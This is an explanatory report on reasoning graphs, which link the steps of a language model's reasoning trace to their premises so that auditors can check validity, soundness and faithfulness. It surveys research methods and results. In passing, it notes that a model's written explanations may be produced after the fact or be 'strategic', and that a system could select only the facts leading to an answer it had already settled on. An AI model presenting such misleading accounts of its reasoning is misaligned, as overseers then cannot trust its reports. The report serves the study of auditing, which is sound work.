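# Reasoning graphs: linking a model's conclusions to their premises in order to audit its reasoning

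## What is a reasoning graph, and what is it for?

A reasoning graph is a diagram of an argument. Its nodes are the statements in the argument, and its arrows run from premises to the conclusions drawn from them. Logic teachers drew such diagrams long before computers existed. In this report, the arguments come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models often write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Researchers redraw that reasoning as a graph to audit it, which means checking which premises each conclusion depends on and whether those premises support it.

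The working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write one as it works on a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A system without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then fitted an explanation to each line. A reasoning system went through the clues first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee beans. Even that short trace contains a muddled sentence, which counts the pencil and the candle as good fits because height and drowning have little to do with how people make or use them. That is, if anything, a reason against both. Because the final answer is still right, a reader who looked only at the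 answer would not notice the muddle.

Traces for harder problems run much longer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, cut 1,260 traces into pieces, each a sentence or part of one, and drew links between them. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2024, averaged 455.6 pieces per trace on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Yet for every model and kind of task, pieces averaged only 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links, counting links of all kinds. Someone checking the four-hundredth piece therefore needs perhaps two of the 399 before it. Those two are usually close by, according to the annotation instructions of Lee and colleagues. A step is harder to check when it depends on something several pages back and the text doesn't show where.

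Even people who know reasoning models well can get lost in a reasoning trace. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users a trace with errors in it and asked them to find the wrong steps and their causes. Several complained about the length, and four could not trace premises to conclusions, though the survey was small.

Automatic checkers have a related problem with irrelevant context. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which such context made language models worse at arithmetic word problems, and proposes showing the checker only a step and its premises. A finding in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) fits this idea. The models tested often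 wrote proofs containing bad inferences that the same models rejected when shown them in isolation. Isolating an inference requires knowing which earlier statements it depends on, and a reasoning graph records those dependencies.

### Nodes, links and a box of pens

Take a word problem of the primary-school kind. A shop has 3 boxes of pens with 12 pens in each. It sells 10 pens, and the rest sell at $2 each. How much do the rest bring in? A model's trace might contain three steps, which with the four given facts make seven numbered statements:

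```
(1) 3 boxes ---------------+
                           +--> (5) 36 pens ---+
(2) 12 pens in each box ---+                   |


+--> (6) 26 left ---+
(3) 10 pens sold ------------------------------+                   |


+--> (7) $52
(4) the rest sell at $2 each --------------------------------------+
```

Each numbered statement is a node. A premise link runs from an earlier statement to a later one that the writer derives from it, so (5) has links from (1) and (2), (6) from (5) and (3), and (7) from (6) and (4). The given facts have no incoming links, and *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) calls them the roots of the graph. In *VeryTrace*, a premise must be a given fact, an earlier claim or an assumption that belongs to the context, such as that moving north increases the y-coordinate.

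The graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means that every link has one direction and no path along the links leads back to its starting point. This rules out circular arguments, so if (7) rests on (5), then (5) may not rest on (7). No loop can arise if every premise comes before its conclusion in the text, and a program can check that order without interpreting the text. A DAG allows the same conclusion to be used more than once. If the model went on to work out what share of the stock had sold, it would need (5) again, and a second arrow would leave that node.

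Mukherjee and colleagues set two conditions for a step's premises. The premises must be enough by themselves to verify the step, and they must be minimal, meaning the step can't be verified if any one is removed. Together, (5) and (3) meet both conditions for (6). Adding the price of a pen would break the second condition, since (6) can be verified without it.

Under this definition, a conclusion can have more than one correct set of premises. For example, statement (6) also follows directly from (1), (2) and (3), since 3 × 12 − 10 = 26 pens, and that set is minimal too. Premise links record the set used in the text's own argument.

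Two well-known methods with similar names, Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts, have a different purpose, which is to search for better answers. In Tree of Thoughts, a language model proposes several possible next moves, scores them, extends the promising ones and abandons the others. Graph of Thoughts also lets it merge partial solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places tree and graph search among the methods that improve answers by using more computation when the model is run. An arrow in such a search means roughly "try this next". On the pen problem, a search tree might have one branch that starts by multiplying boxes by pens and another that starts from the price, but the finished tree would not record which premises the $52 depends on. Zhong and colleagues complain that these methods cannot detect errors. That is a little harsh on Tree of Thoughts, since the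 model does score its partial solutions, but those scores rate how promising a branch looks and don't check a conclusion against named premises.

### Premises that work only together

To work out how many pens the shop has left, we need to know both that it started with 36 and that it sold 10. Scholars of argument call such premises linked. *Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective* (1998), a conference paper on the theory of argument, describes each linked premise as incomplete by itself, so that removing one leaves a gap. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation*, an online entry from a French linguistics laboratory, gives an example in which "all members of this society are over 30" supports "Peter is over 30" only when combined with "Peter is a member". In a convergent argument, by contrast, each premise gives the conclusion some support by itself.

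Two plain arrows into (6) could mean that (6) needs both premises or that either would be enough. A hyperedge removes this ambiguity by using a single link from a set of premises to a conclusion, here {5, 3} → 6. The drawing above shows this by joining the lines before the arrowhead. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) uses an ampersand for the same purpose in its collection of 1,840 worked explanations of school science questions. For example, "sent2 & sent5 -> int1" means that the second and fifth source sentences together yield the first intermediate conclusion.

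This difference matters when an auditor removes a premise. Suppose the question had also stated that the shop began with three dozen pens (8). Then (5) would have two independent supports, {1, 2} and {8}. If (1) turned out to be a misreading, (5) would still follow from (8). An auditor couldn't tell this from a graph with three plain arrows into (5).

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bases its checking procedure on this distinction. The procedure works backwards from the statement under audit. The statement is supported if every premise in at least one of its premise sets traces back, by the same rule, to the question. If any premise in a set doesn't, the procedure tries the next set. If every set fails, the statement counts as unsupported, no matter how many arrows lead into it.

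### What it takes for a step to follow

The relation that a premise link is supposed to mark is entailment, and researchers use the word in a strict and a loose sense.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) uses the strict definition of entailment. A set of premises S entails a conclusion C, written S ⊨ C, when every interpretation that makes all of S true also makes C true. A program can test this by adding the denial of C to the premises and searching for an interpretation that satisfies them all. If none exists (if S ∪ {¬C} is unsatisfiable), C follows. Premises that contradict one another entail every conclusion by this test, because no interpretation satisfies them, so Ansari and Liza first check that the premises are consistent.

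Ordinary prose seldom meets the strict standard. For example, (6) does not strictly follow from (5) and (3), because the ten pens might have come from somewhere else, or the shop might have lost a few. Even (5) assumes that there are no loose pens. People solving the problem don't write these assumptions down.

*VeriCoT* (2025), which translates reasoning steps into logic and checks them, handles the same kind of gap, where a step depends on an unstated premise such as "a father is a parent". When a step neither follows from nor contradicts what the trace has established, a language model suggests missing premises from the context or from common sense. The method discards any that contradict earlier statements and adds the rest. This makes the argument formally complete, but someone still has to read the added premises, because a false premise can be consistent with everything before it,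 and enough extra premises might make a bad step appear valid.

The loose sense comes from research on language processing, where it is called textual entailment. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) say that one text entails another if a person with ordinary background knowledge would infer from the first that the second is most likely true. They accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain, and inferences that relied on common knowledge, such as that a country's capital lies in that country. Dalvi and colleagues similarly asked their annotators for conclusions that "a person would typically infer".

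This standard suits prose far better, and graphs of ordinary prose mostly have to use it, but people disagree about what is likely. On the 2007 test set, two annotators gave the same verdict in 87.8% of cases on average, and the organisers discarded 19.2% of the pairs because of disagreement. Kohli and colleagues try to keep some of the strictness by using two labels, "entailment" for strong deductive support and "implied" for weaker support, such as a doctor's inference from symptoms to a probable cause.

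### Three questions for an auditor

Now let the model make a slip in (5) and write 38 pens. If it carries on correctly from there, the rest of the trace changes too:

```
(5) 38 pens    from 1 and 2    does not follow, and is false
(6) 28 left    from 5 and 3    follows, but (5) is false
(7) $56        from 6 and 4    follows, but (6) is false
```

The subtraction in (6) and the multiplication in (7) are correct. Both steps are valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the cited premises, whether or not those premises are true. They are no longer sound, because soundness also requires all the premises to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: if all toasters were made of gold, and everything made of gold were a time-travel device, then toasters would be time-travel devices. Mukherjee and colleagues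 call a step like (6) or (7) an accumulation error. Distinguishing validity from soundness saves an auditor work, because only (5) needs repair, while (6) and (7) just need recalculating.

A different mistake shows why the final answer is a poor guide to the reasoning. Suppose the model writes 38 in (5) but still has 26 pens left in (6) and $52 in (7). Step (6) doesn't follow from its premises, yet it is true, and so is the answer. Step (7) even counts as sound, because the test for soundness covers only the premises that the step cites, and "26 left" happens to be correct. Finding the error requires following the links back from (7) to (6) and (5).

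An auditor can thus check separately whether each step follows from its premises and whether it is true. These checks require different tools. Chen and colleagues search the web to check facts and use a logic solver to check inferences. In one of their examples, a trace dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction follows from the date, but the launch was in 1990. A tool that checks only the links will miss this error. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that their own tool may pass later statements that follow coherently from a false early premise.

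Whether a step follows also depends on which premises it cites. Ansari and Liza tested 386 solutions to logic problems in which human authors had cited the premises for every step. Only 202 passed in full. Of the 230 steps that did not follow from their citations, 191 did follow when the solver was given all the premises of the problem, so most failures came from missing citations. The researchers checked the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning, 11 to the translation into logic and 7 to the dataset. A failed check is a reason to examine a step, but the reasoning behind it is quite often fine.

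Both questions concern the text, so anyone who has the trace and some way of checking facts can answer them without access to the model. The remaining question, whether this is how the model got its answer, concerns the model. A trace is faithful if it correctly represents what led the model to its answer. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that written explanations may be incomplete, produced after the fact, or strategic. In the riddle, for example, the explanation for the sugar-cube answer came after the answer, so it cannot have produced it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and so could have produced it, but the order alone does not establish that it did.

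In the pens example, the model may have used the 36 in (5) to get 26, as the links indicate. It may instead have computed 3 × 12 − 10 in a single step and written (5) because solutions to such problems usually contain a line like that. The text would be the same in both cases, with every step valid and sound, and only experiments on the model could tell them apart. A faithful trace can also be a bad argument. If the model did start from 38 pens and take away ten, the trace that ends in $56 is unsound but faithful, and an auditor can use it to find where the model went wrong.

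## How can a model be made to cite its premises by number?

The most direct way to get a reasoning graph is to have the model write the links itself. It numbers its statements and, at each step, cites the numbers of the statements it uses. Researchers tested the main designs between 2021 and 2023 on models long since superseded, so the scores are outdated, but newer systems still follow the same designs.

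### Trees built by hand

Models first learned the format from people. Dalvi and colleagues called their collection of 1,840 science explanations EntailmentBank, and three trained students built its trees. Each question came with its correct answer and a shortlist of facts that might be relevant. The student joined facts into an intermediate conclusion, joined that with further facts, and carried on until a conclusion answered the question. Another annotator then reviewed each step. A tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole collection about 600 paid hours. On average, a tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 entailment steps. (The paper's introduction gives 6.6 and 2.7, but the higher figures fit its totals of 5,881 steps in 1,840 trees.)

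One small tree explains what type of galaxy the Milky Way is. The wording here comes from a copy of the data on the website Hugging Face, *entailment bank*, and the arrows follow the researchers' own notation:

```
sent1: Spiral is a kind of shape.
sent2: Galaxies can be classified by shape.
sent3: The Milky Way is spiral in shape.
sent4: The Milky Way is a kind of galaxy.
```

sent1 & sent2        -> int1:  Spiral galaxy is a type of galaxy.
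int1 & sent3 & sent4 -> hypot: The Milky Way is a kind of spiral galaxy.
```

The label "hypot" stands for the hypothesis, which is the question and its correct answer rewritten as one statement.

Even in this tree, int1 doesn't strictly follow from sent1 and sent2, because a cube is also a kind of shape but there is no cubic type of galaxy. Int1 is also superfluous, since the final conclusion follows from sent3 and sent4 alone. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, a later paper that shares several authors with EntailmentBank, attributes the noise in such datasets to the lack of a clear protocol for deciding which steps are valid.

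Dalvi and colleagues then trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to write such trees. When its input held only the right facts, 35.3% of its trees matched the experts' exactly. The figure fell to 25.6% when irrelevant facts were mixed in, and to 2.9% when the facts came from a search of the whole corpus. Exact matching undercounts valid trees, because the same facts often combine in several valid ways. When the researchers judged 50 trees from the easiest setting by hand, they accepted 58%.

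The researchers sampled 100 individual steps from imperfect trees and found 30 of them correct. The most common failure, accounting for 47% of the incorrect steps, was a conclusion that didn't follow from the cited sentences because the model had used something stated elsewhere in its input. The researchers had also given the model the correct answer along with the question, so its tree can show that the answer follows from known facts, but not how a model would have found it.

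*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) picks the answer whose tree of supporting premises scores highest. The system works backwards from each candidate answer, proposing premises that would entail it. It then prompts the same model to judge whether each premise is true and whether the step holds, and multiplies the model's confidence in these into a score for the tree. For instance, the model gave an uncertain answer on whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but gave high confidence to the premises that armour is metal and that metals conduct. On one set of science questions the method scored 75.2%, the same as asking the model directly. Annotators found that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of the explanations, against 34% for an earlier system. Tafjord and colleagues call these chains "faithful", by which they mean only that the answer follows from the chain.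 Why the model gives high confidence to one premise and low confidence to another remains unknown.

### Drawing each conclusion from its premises alone

If a model slips in facts that it hasn't cited, one remedy is to withhold everything else. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built a system on this idea. They first defined what it should produce:

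- A reasoning step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of statements (the selection) and i is a single statement (the inference).
- A reasoning trace is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where C is the set of given statements (the context) and T is a sequence of steps.
- A trace is connected if every selected statement either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
- A trace is valid if it is connected and every inference logically follows from its selection.

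In the pen problem, C holds the given facts (1) to (4), and the steps are ⟨{1, 2}, 5⟩, ⟨{5, 3}, 6⟩ and ⟨{6, 4}, 7⟩. A program can look up each cited number to test whether the trace is connected, but testing validity requires judging whether the premises of each step entail its conclusion. If the model writes 38 pens in (5), the trace is still connected but no longer valid.

The system has two main parts, a selection model and an inference model, each a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. The selection model receives the question and the context and writes labels such as "sent 3". A program discards everything in its output except the labels and replaces each label with the original sentence, so the selection model can't alter or invent facts. The inference model receives only those sentences, without the question or the rest of the context. It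 writes one conclusion, which is added to the context for the next round.

Suppose such a system has reached (5) in the pen problem. The selection model might choose (5) and (3), and the program would then give the inference model "The shop has 36 pens. We know that it sells 10 pens." The inference model should conclude that 26 are left. It can't use the price of a pen at this step, because that isn't in its input.

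Another model, the halter, checks after each round whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter picks the answer choice that best matches the inference. If no inference is enough within a set number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown". To improve the trace, the system can also generate several candidate steps at a time and use a further model, the value function, to score them and select which to keep.

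Creswell and Shanahan compared this system with a model that wrote a whole proof and then the answer in one pass. On science questions with irrelevant facts in the context, that model made up facts in 60% of problems, and the new system in none. Isolating the steps also didn't lower accuracy much. In the fairest comparison, against a model that wrote whole proofs but had the same halter and search, the new system scored higher on logic puzzles (88.1% to 85.4%) and lower on those science questions (72.9% to 76.2%).

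They also tested whether the answers depended on the traces. In the logic puzzles, which ask whether a statement is true or false, they removed the facts and left only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. The one-go model's accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%, which suggests that its answers had depended little on its proofs. The new system, without search, fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, largely because it now mostly answered "Unknown". A similar test on science questions, using the context from a different problem, gives weaker evidence. The new system got 9.4% right and the one-go model 30.0%, but guessing among the four choices would get about 25% right, and only the new system could decline to guess.

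In this design, a missing link is fairly trustworthy, but a link that is present guarantees less. If no link runs from (4) to (6), then the price had no influence on the inference model when it wrote (6), except through the choice of premises. If a link is present, the inference model may still have ignored one of the two sentences it was given, or filled a gap with knowledge from its training, and the trace would look the same. Creswell and Shanahan also acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every inference follows. For example, if the selection model picks two unrelated sentences, the inference may be nonsense.

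The larger gap is that the trace doesn't record why the selection model chose the facts it did. The model has the question and all the facts in its input, so it may have worked out what the argument needs, matched words in the question, or settled on an answer and picked the sentences that lead there. If the context contains facts for and against hiring someone, a system that selects only the facts against could build a trace in which every step is valid, and an auditor who checked only the steps would find nothing wrong. The value function adds another unexplained choice, since it too receives the question.

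Later systems built on general-purpose models use the same kind of isolation. With a prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model plans its solution to a problem as a list of nodes and lists the earlier nodes that each one depends on. A program then sends each node to a separate call of the model, which receives only that node's question, its parents' values, and an instruction to use those values exactly and not recompute them. The planning call still receives the whole problem, so the reasons for the plan are as hidden as the reasons for a selection.

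### Natural Program

Creswell and Shanahan had to train each part of their system. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted a format that an ordinary chatbot could pick up from one worked example in its prompt. In their format, Natural Program, the model begins by listing the statements in the question, each with a number, and the question itself gets a number too. Every reasoning step then takes the next number and a heading of the form "#n (by ...)", which should list the smallest set of earlier statements that the step uses. The last step carries the tag "Final Step", cites the question and gives the answer. The pen problem comes out like this:

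```
#1. The shop has 3 boxes of pens.
#2. Each box has 12 pens.
#3. The shop sells 10 pens.
#4. The rest of the pens sell at $2 each.
#5. How much do the rest bring in?
```

#6. (by #1 #2) Step 1: Calculate how many pens the shop has.
    Number of pens: 3 * 12 = 36
#7. (by #3 #6) Step 2: Calculate how many pens are left.
    Pens left: 36 - 10 = 26
#8. (by #4 #7) Step 3: Calculate what the rest bring in.
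    Money from the rest: 26 * $2 = $52
#9. (by #5 #8) Final Step: The original question is #5.
    The rest bring in $52.
```

The steps have higher numbers than in the earlier drawing because the question takes #5. A step may use common knowledge without citing it, such as the number of days in November. (Other formats also give each step a type, or write it as code that a program can run.)

Since the headings have a fixed form, a program can pick out the premises of any step and have the model check that step separately. A chain passes only if every step passes. The request for #7 would contain #3, #6, the text of #7, and an instruction to double-check the reasoning and finish with "yes" or "no". A poster by Ling and colleagues shows such a request for a problem about planting maple trees. The request contains the number of trees before and after the planting, followed by the subtraction,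 and leaves out the question.

This resembles Creswell and Shanahan's design, but their inference model is given only the selected premises when it draws a conclusion. In Natural Program, the model has the whole question and all its earlier steps in its input while it writes, and only the checking is limited to the cited premises.

### Whole chains and single steps

Ling and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to judge whether whole chains of reasoning written in ordinary text were valid. They used 50 valid chains and 50 with mistakes for each of six kinds of problem. Without examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy was between 50% and 52% on every kind. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it was right about 98% of the valid chains and 4% of the faulty ones. It called nearly every chain valid, which gives about 50% accuracy when half the chains are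 valid.

They suspected that irrelevant premises were distracting the model, so they had it check single steps in the Natural Program format, and varied what else was in the prompt. Averaged over the six kinds of problem, the results were:

| What GPT-3.5-turbo received | Valid ones accepted | Faulty ones caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain, two worked examples | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with all earlier statements, one worked example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
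| One step with its cited premises, no example | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| One step with its cited premises, one worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the premises the model received, so comparing them gives the best evidence that the links helped. The third row shows that the links weren't enough without a worked example of how to check a step. The first and last rows are harder to compare because the chains in the first row were not in the Natural Program format. The paper also describes the faulty half of the step-by-step tests as 50 chains in one place and as 50 steps in another. Which of these was used could affect the scores, since a chain with many steps gives the checker more chances to flag an error.

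On GSM8K, the full method correctly judged 84% of both the valid and the faulty reasoning. Overall, it missed nearly half of the faulty cases and rejected 15% of the valid ones, compared with 3% for the whole-chain check. It caught only 6% of the faulty cases on a task of joining the last letters of a list of words. Ling and colleagues think this is because every step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so there is nothing irrelevant to remove.

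A model can misread a problem without making an error in any step. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has now. GPT-3.5-turbo interpreted "pennies" as a unit of money and converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The conversion is correct, so checking the step against its premises doesn't reveal the misreading.

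In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, checking the reasoning slightly lowered the accuracy of final answers. The model wrote ten chains per problem, and the most common answer was used. Without any checking, the new format scored 87.05% on GSM8K, against 87.62% for ordinary chains. It did better than ordinary chains on the other five kinds of problem, by a wide margin on the last-letters task (92.98% against 81.60%). When chains that failed the check were removed before the vote, accuracy fell on all six, by between 0.13 and 1.04 points, leaving GSM8K at 86.01%.

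The loss on GSM8K can be explained by the 8.4% of problems where the vote was close, since the check was unlikely to change the result in the others. In the close cases, it removed 46.2% of the chains with right answers and 40.6% of those with wrong ones, so the right answers lost more votes. But 76.3% of the right-answer chains it removed contained faulty reasoning. The published figures imply that the check reduced the share of right-answer chains with faulty reasoning from about 47% to 22% in these cases. Someone who only wants the answer would be slightly better off without the check, but an auditor would probably accept the loss because a right answer that passes is much more likely to be based on sound reasoning.

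### Cited premises and used premises

The only error in some of the "faulty" chains was a citation. In one, the premises were that 0.81 inches of rain fell in March (#1) and that April had 0.35 inches less (#2). GPT-3.5-turbo correctly worked out 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but under a heading that cited only #2, even though the 0.81 comes from #1. Ling and colleagues call this use of an uncited premise a grounding error, and their checker caught it. In another of their examples, the checker accepted uncited numbers because it wrongly treated them as derivable from the cited ones.

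The model can also make the opposite error, citing a premise it didn't use, and the text may not show it. If the model reached the $52 another way, such as by the single-step calculation described earlier, it could still write #6 to #9 with every premise cited correctly.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites cases in which models made errors in their written steps but still reached the correct answer, which suggests that the steps left out some of the computation.

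Experiments can sometimes show whether a model used what it cited. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) describes small models that answer questions about videos and cite regions of particular frames as they reason. In one chain of reasoning, covering the cited regions changed the answer, while covering regions of the same size elsewhere did not. In another, the model correctly cited a baby in three frames, but covering all three regions did not change its answer. The model may still have used those regions, since other parts of the video may have held the same information. Both chains had correct citations, so an auditor could not have told from reading them which answer depended on the cited regions.

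*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) prompts Gemini, GPT and Qwen3 models with examples so that each step of a solution states its parents, its justification and its conclusion. When a model reasons at length before answering, this covers only the final solution shown to the user, which the model may well write after it has already found the answer. The reasoning trace, with its dead ends and corrections, is left out. Someone has to add links to the trace afterwards, as Mukherjee and colleagues do.

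## Can the links be recovered from ordinary text, and do they help to find errors?

Most reasoning traces don't cite the premises of each step. A model writes "so 26 are left", and anyone who wants a graph has to work out that the 26 came from 36 and 10. Natural Program avoids this problem by requiring the model to cite premises in a set format. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the solution unchanged and use a second model, the extractor, to add the links. They call the result a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain (PARC). Their experiments on mathematics problems test whether a model can recover the links and whether the links help it to find mistakes.

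### Asking for the premises

In the notation of Mukherjee and colleagues, F(s | P) is 1 if one can verify step s from the set P, and 0 if not. Their two conditions on a premise set, that it is enough and that it is minimal, then become:

- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1
- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0, for every sⱼ in Pᵢ

Nobody computes F exactly. In practice, a language model reads the question, the solution so far and the next step, then lists the earlier steps that the next one relies on and explains why each is necessary. This is the "aggregative" approach. Chen and colleagues give GPT-5 almost the same prompt in their tool for diagnosing traces.

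The alternative, "dyadic" approach is to ask the model, one earlier step at a time, whether that step is a premise of the new one. This takes more computation, because the number of questions grows with the square of the solution's length, and it mostly did worse. On correct solutions to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o found 99% of the reference links this way, against 94% when it listed all the premises at once, but only 75% of the links it proposed matched the reference, against 89%. On solutions with artificially inserted errors, both figures fell. The models often included premises of premises, which in the pen problem would mean linking the 36 pens directly to the $52, even though the 36 affects the $52 only through the 26.

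### The faulty pens again

PARC treats the whole question as Step 0, so the four given facts about the pens share one node. Here is the solution in which the model writes 38 instead of 36 and carries on correctly from there:

| Step | Premises | Arithmetic | Logic | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 38 pens | 0 | wrong | – | error |
| 2. 38 − 10 = 28 left | 0, 1 | right | follows | accumulation error |
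| 3. 28 × $2 = $56 | 0, 2 | right | follows | accumulation error |

The algorithm has three stages. It first extracts the premises of every step, which gives the second column. A language model then checks each step twice. The arithmetic check gives the model only the step. The logic check also gives it the question and the step's premises, and tells it to assume that the premises are correct. Steps 2 and 3 pass both checks.

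The last stage needs no language model. A program follows the links and relabels any step that passed its checks but has a wrong premise. Step 2 becomes an accumulation error because of Step 1, and Step 3 because of Step 2. (The published pseudocode just says "incorrect" here. For the label to travel beyond the first link, "incorrect" has to include accumulation errors, which fits the paper's definition of a correct step as one whose premises are also correct.)

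In the other slip, the model writes 38 pens but still has 26 left and $52 at the end. Step 2 fails because 38 − 10 isn't 26. Step 3 is then labeled an accumulation error, even though the 26 and the $52 are both right. A statement with this label rests on a bad step but may still be true.

If the extractor misses the link from Step 1 to Step 2, the logic check receives "38 − 10 = 28" with a question that doesn't contain the number 38, and it will probably report a new error. This is why Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall (the share of the true links that an extractor finds) than about precision (the share of its proposed links that are true). They argue that a step can still be verified when it has an extra premise.

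That is fair for the logic check, but an extra link can cause a mistake in the last stage. Suppose the solution also included the correct remark that the ten pens already sold would have brought in $20 at the same price. A needless link from Step 1 would cause this remark to be classified as an accumulation error.

### How well models find the links

To test extractors, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, solve problems from GSM8K, the harder competition set MATH, and two other collections. They kept a sample of correct and incorrect solutions, then had GPT-4o insert errors into correct ones and adjust the later steps to match. The resulting 607 solutions contain 3,639 steps. Of these, 764 contain an error of their own and 741 are accumulation errors, so about half of the faulty steps are wrong only because they rely on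 earlier errors.

OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference labels for both links and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with the links in 4 and the error labels in 5. The disputed links were mostly extra premises. The check is reassuring but small, and people reviewing a proposed link may accept one they wouldn't have drawn themselves, so the scores below mainly measure agreement with o1-preview.

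| Extractor | GSM8K recall | GSM8K precision | MATH recall | MATH precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 90% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 81% | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 66% | 82% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 67% | 60% | 56% |

The larger models, all from 2024, missed few links but added many that were not in the reference, especially on MATH, where these made up about three in ten of their links. The solutions also averaged only six steps, which makes them an easier test than traces with hundreds of pieces and many doubts and dead ends.

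### Checking a step against its premises only

Mukherjee and colleagues then compared PARC with a checker that received the whole solution so far. The table gives the share of steps that each checker labelled correctly in the wrong GSM8K solutions. The last column averages over solutions.

| Checker | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
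| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 97% | 61% | 12% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, full context | 96% | 48% | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% | 65% |

The biggest gain is on accumulation errors, but it is weak evidence that a shorter context helps. The full-context checker had to choose among four labels at once. It was instructed to consider only whether the current step was valid, and to mark the step correct unless it found a specific error. An accumulation error is a valid step, so those instructions make the wrong label likely. With PARC, the model never has to recognise accumulation errors, because the program identifies them from the links.

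The gain on steps with their own error is better evidence that a shorter context helps, although PARC also splits the check into two simpler prompts, which may help regardless of the context. Ling and colleagues earlier changed only the premises shown to the checker and also found a gain, so the shorter context probably accounts for part of PARC's gain.

Shortening the context can also reduce accuracy. On MATH, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60% to 55%. On the correct solutions it fell from 91% to 51%, so the model rejected about half of the good steps. Giving it the reference links hardly helped (52%), so the problem was in checking the steps, not in extracting the links. Better links made only a modest difference for stronger models too. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 82% on GSM8K with its own links and 81% with the reference links. The largest gap for GPT-4o, on one of the other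 two collections, was 79% with its own links against 83% with the reference links.

Artificially inserted errors were easier to catch. Given only the premises, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in the GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, but 65% in the solutions that Llama had got wrong unaided. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 86% and 75% correctly. Inserting errors makes a test easy to build, because the builder knows where each error is, but such a test overstates how well checkers perform.

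### Searching for support instead of asking for it

Kohli and colleagues test possible premise sets and keep the ones that appear to support the statement, rather than having a model name the premises. Each test is a case of natural language inference (NLI), the current name for judging textual entailment. A language model receives only the candidate premises and the conclusion, and labels their relationship as entailment, implied, neutral or contradiction.

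A candidate set holds one or two earlier segments of the trace. The tenth segment has 45 such sets and the four-hundredth would have 79,800, so trying them all is realistic only for short traces. Because a set holds at most two segments, a conclusion that needs three separate premises can't get full support.

A program then prunes the links. It keeps an "entailment" link at any distance, but keeps an "implied" link only if the nearest premise is one or two segments back, because a weak link over a longer distance often reflects a shared topic. If a single premise already gives strong support, the program drops the pairs that add nothing to it. The remaining links form the hypergraph for the backward search described earlier, which sorts segments into supported and unsupported. A segment with no usable link into it is labeled separately as an "orphan", and segments that contradict an earlier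 one also count as failures.

Kohli and colleagues tested the method on 100 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and on 40 real cases from children's urology. In the clinical cases, a small model recommended the next step and explained why, and two physicians labelled its 305 segments. Partly true and inconclusive segments counted as bad. The comparison was with language models that judged each segment directly:

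| Method, clinical cases | Good segments accepted | Bad segments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, judging directly | 95% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hypergraph audit | 53% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B, judging directly | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3-30B, hypergraph audit | 59% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly | 90% | 59% |

The direct judges accepted far too many bad segments, and Qwen3-30B's judgments were about as useful as approving everything. Kohli and colleagues report a balanced score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of good segments accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. The audit raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.34 to 0.58. But the audits scored between 0.55 and 0.58, only slightly above the 0.50 expected from a coin toss.

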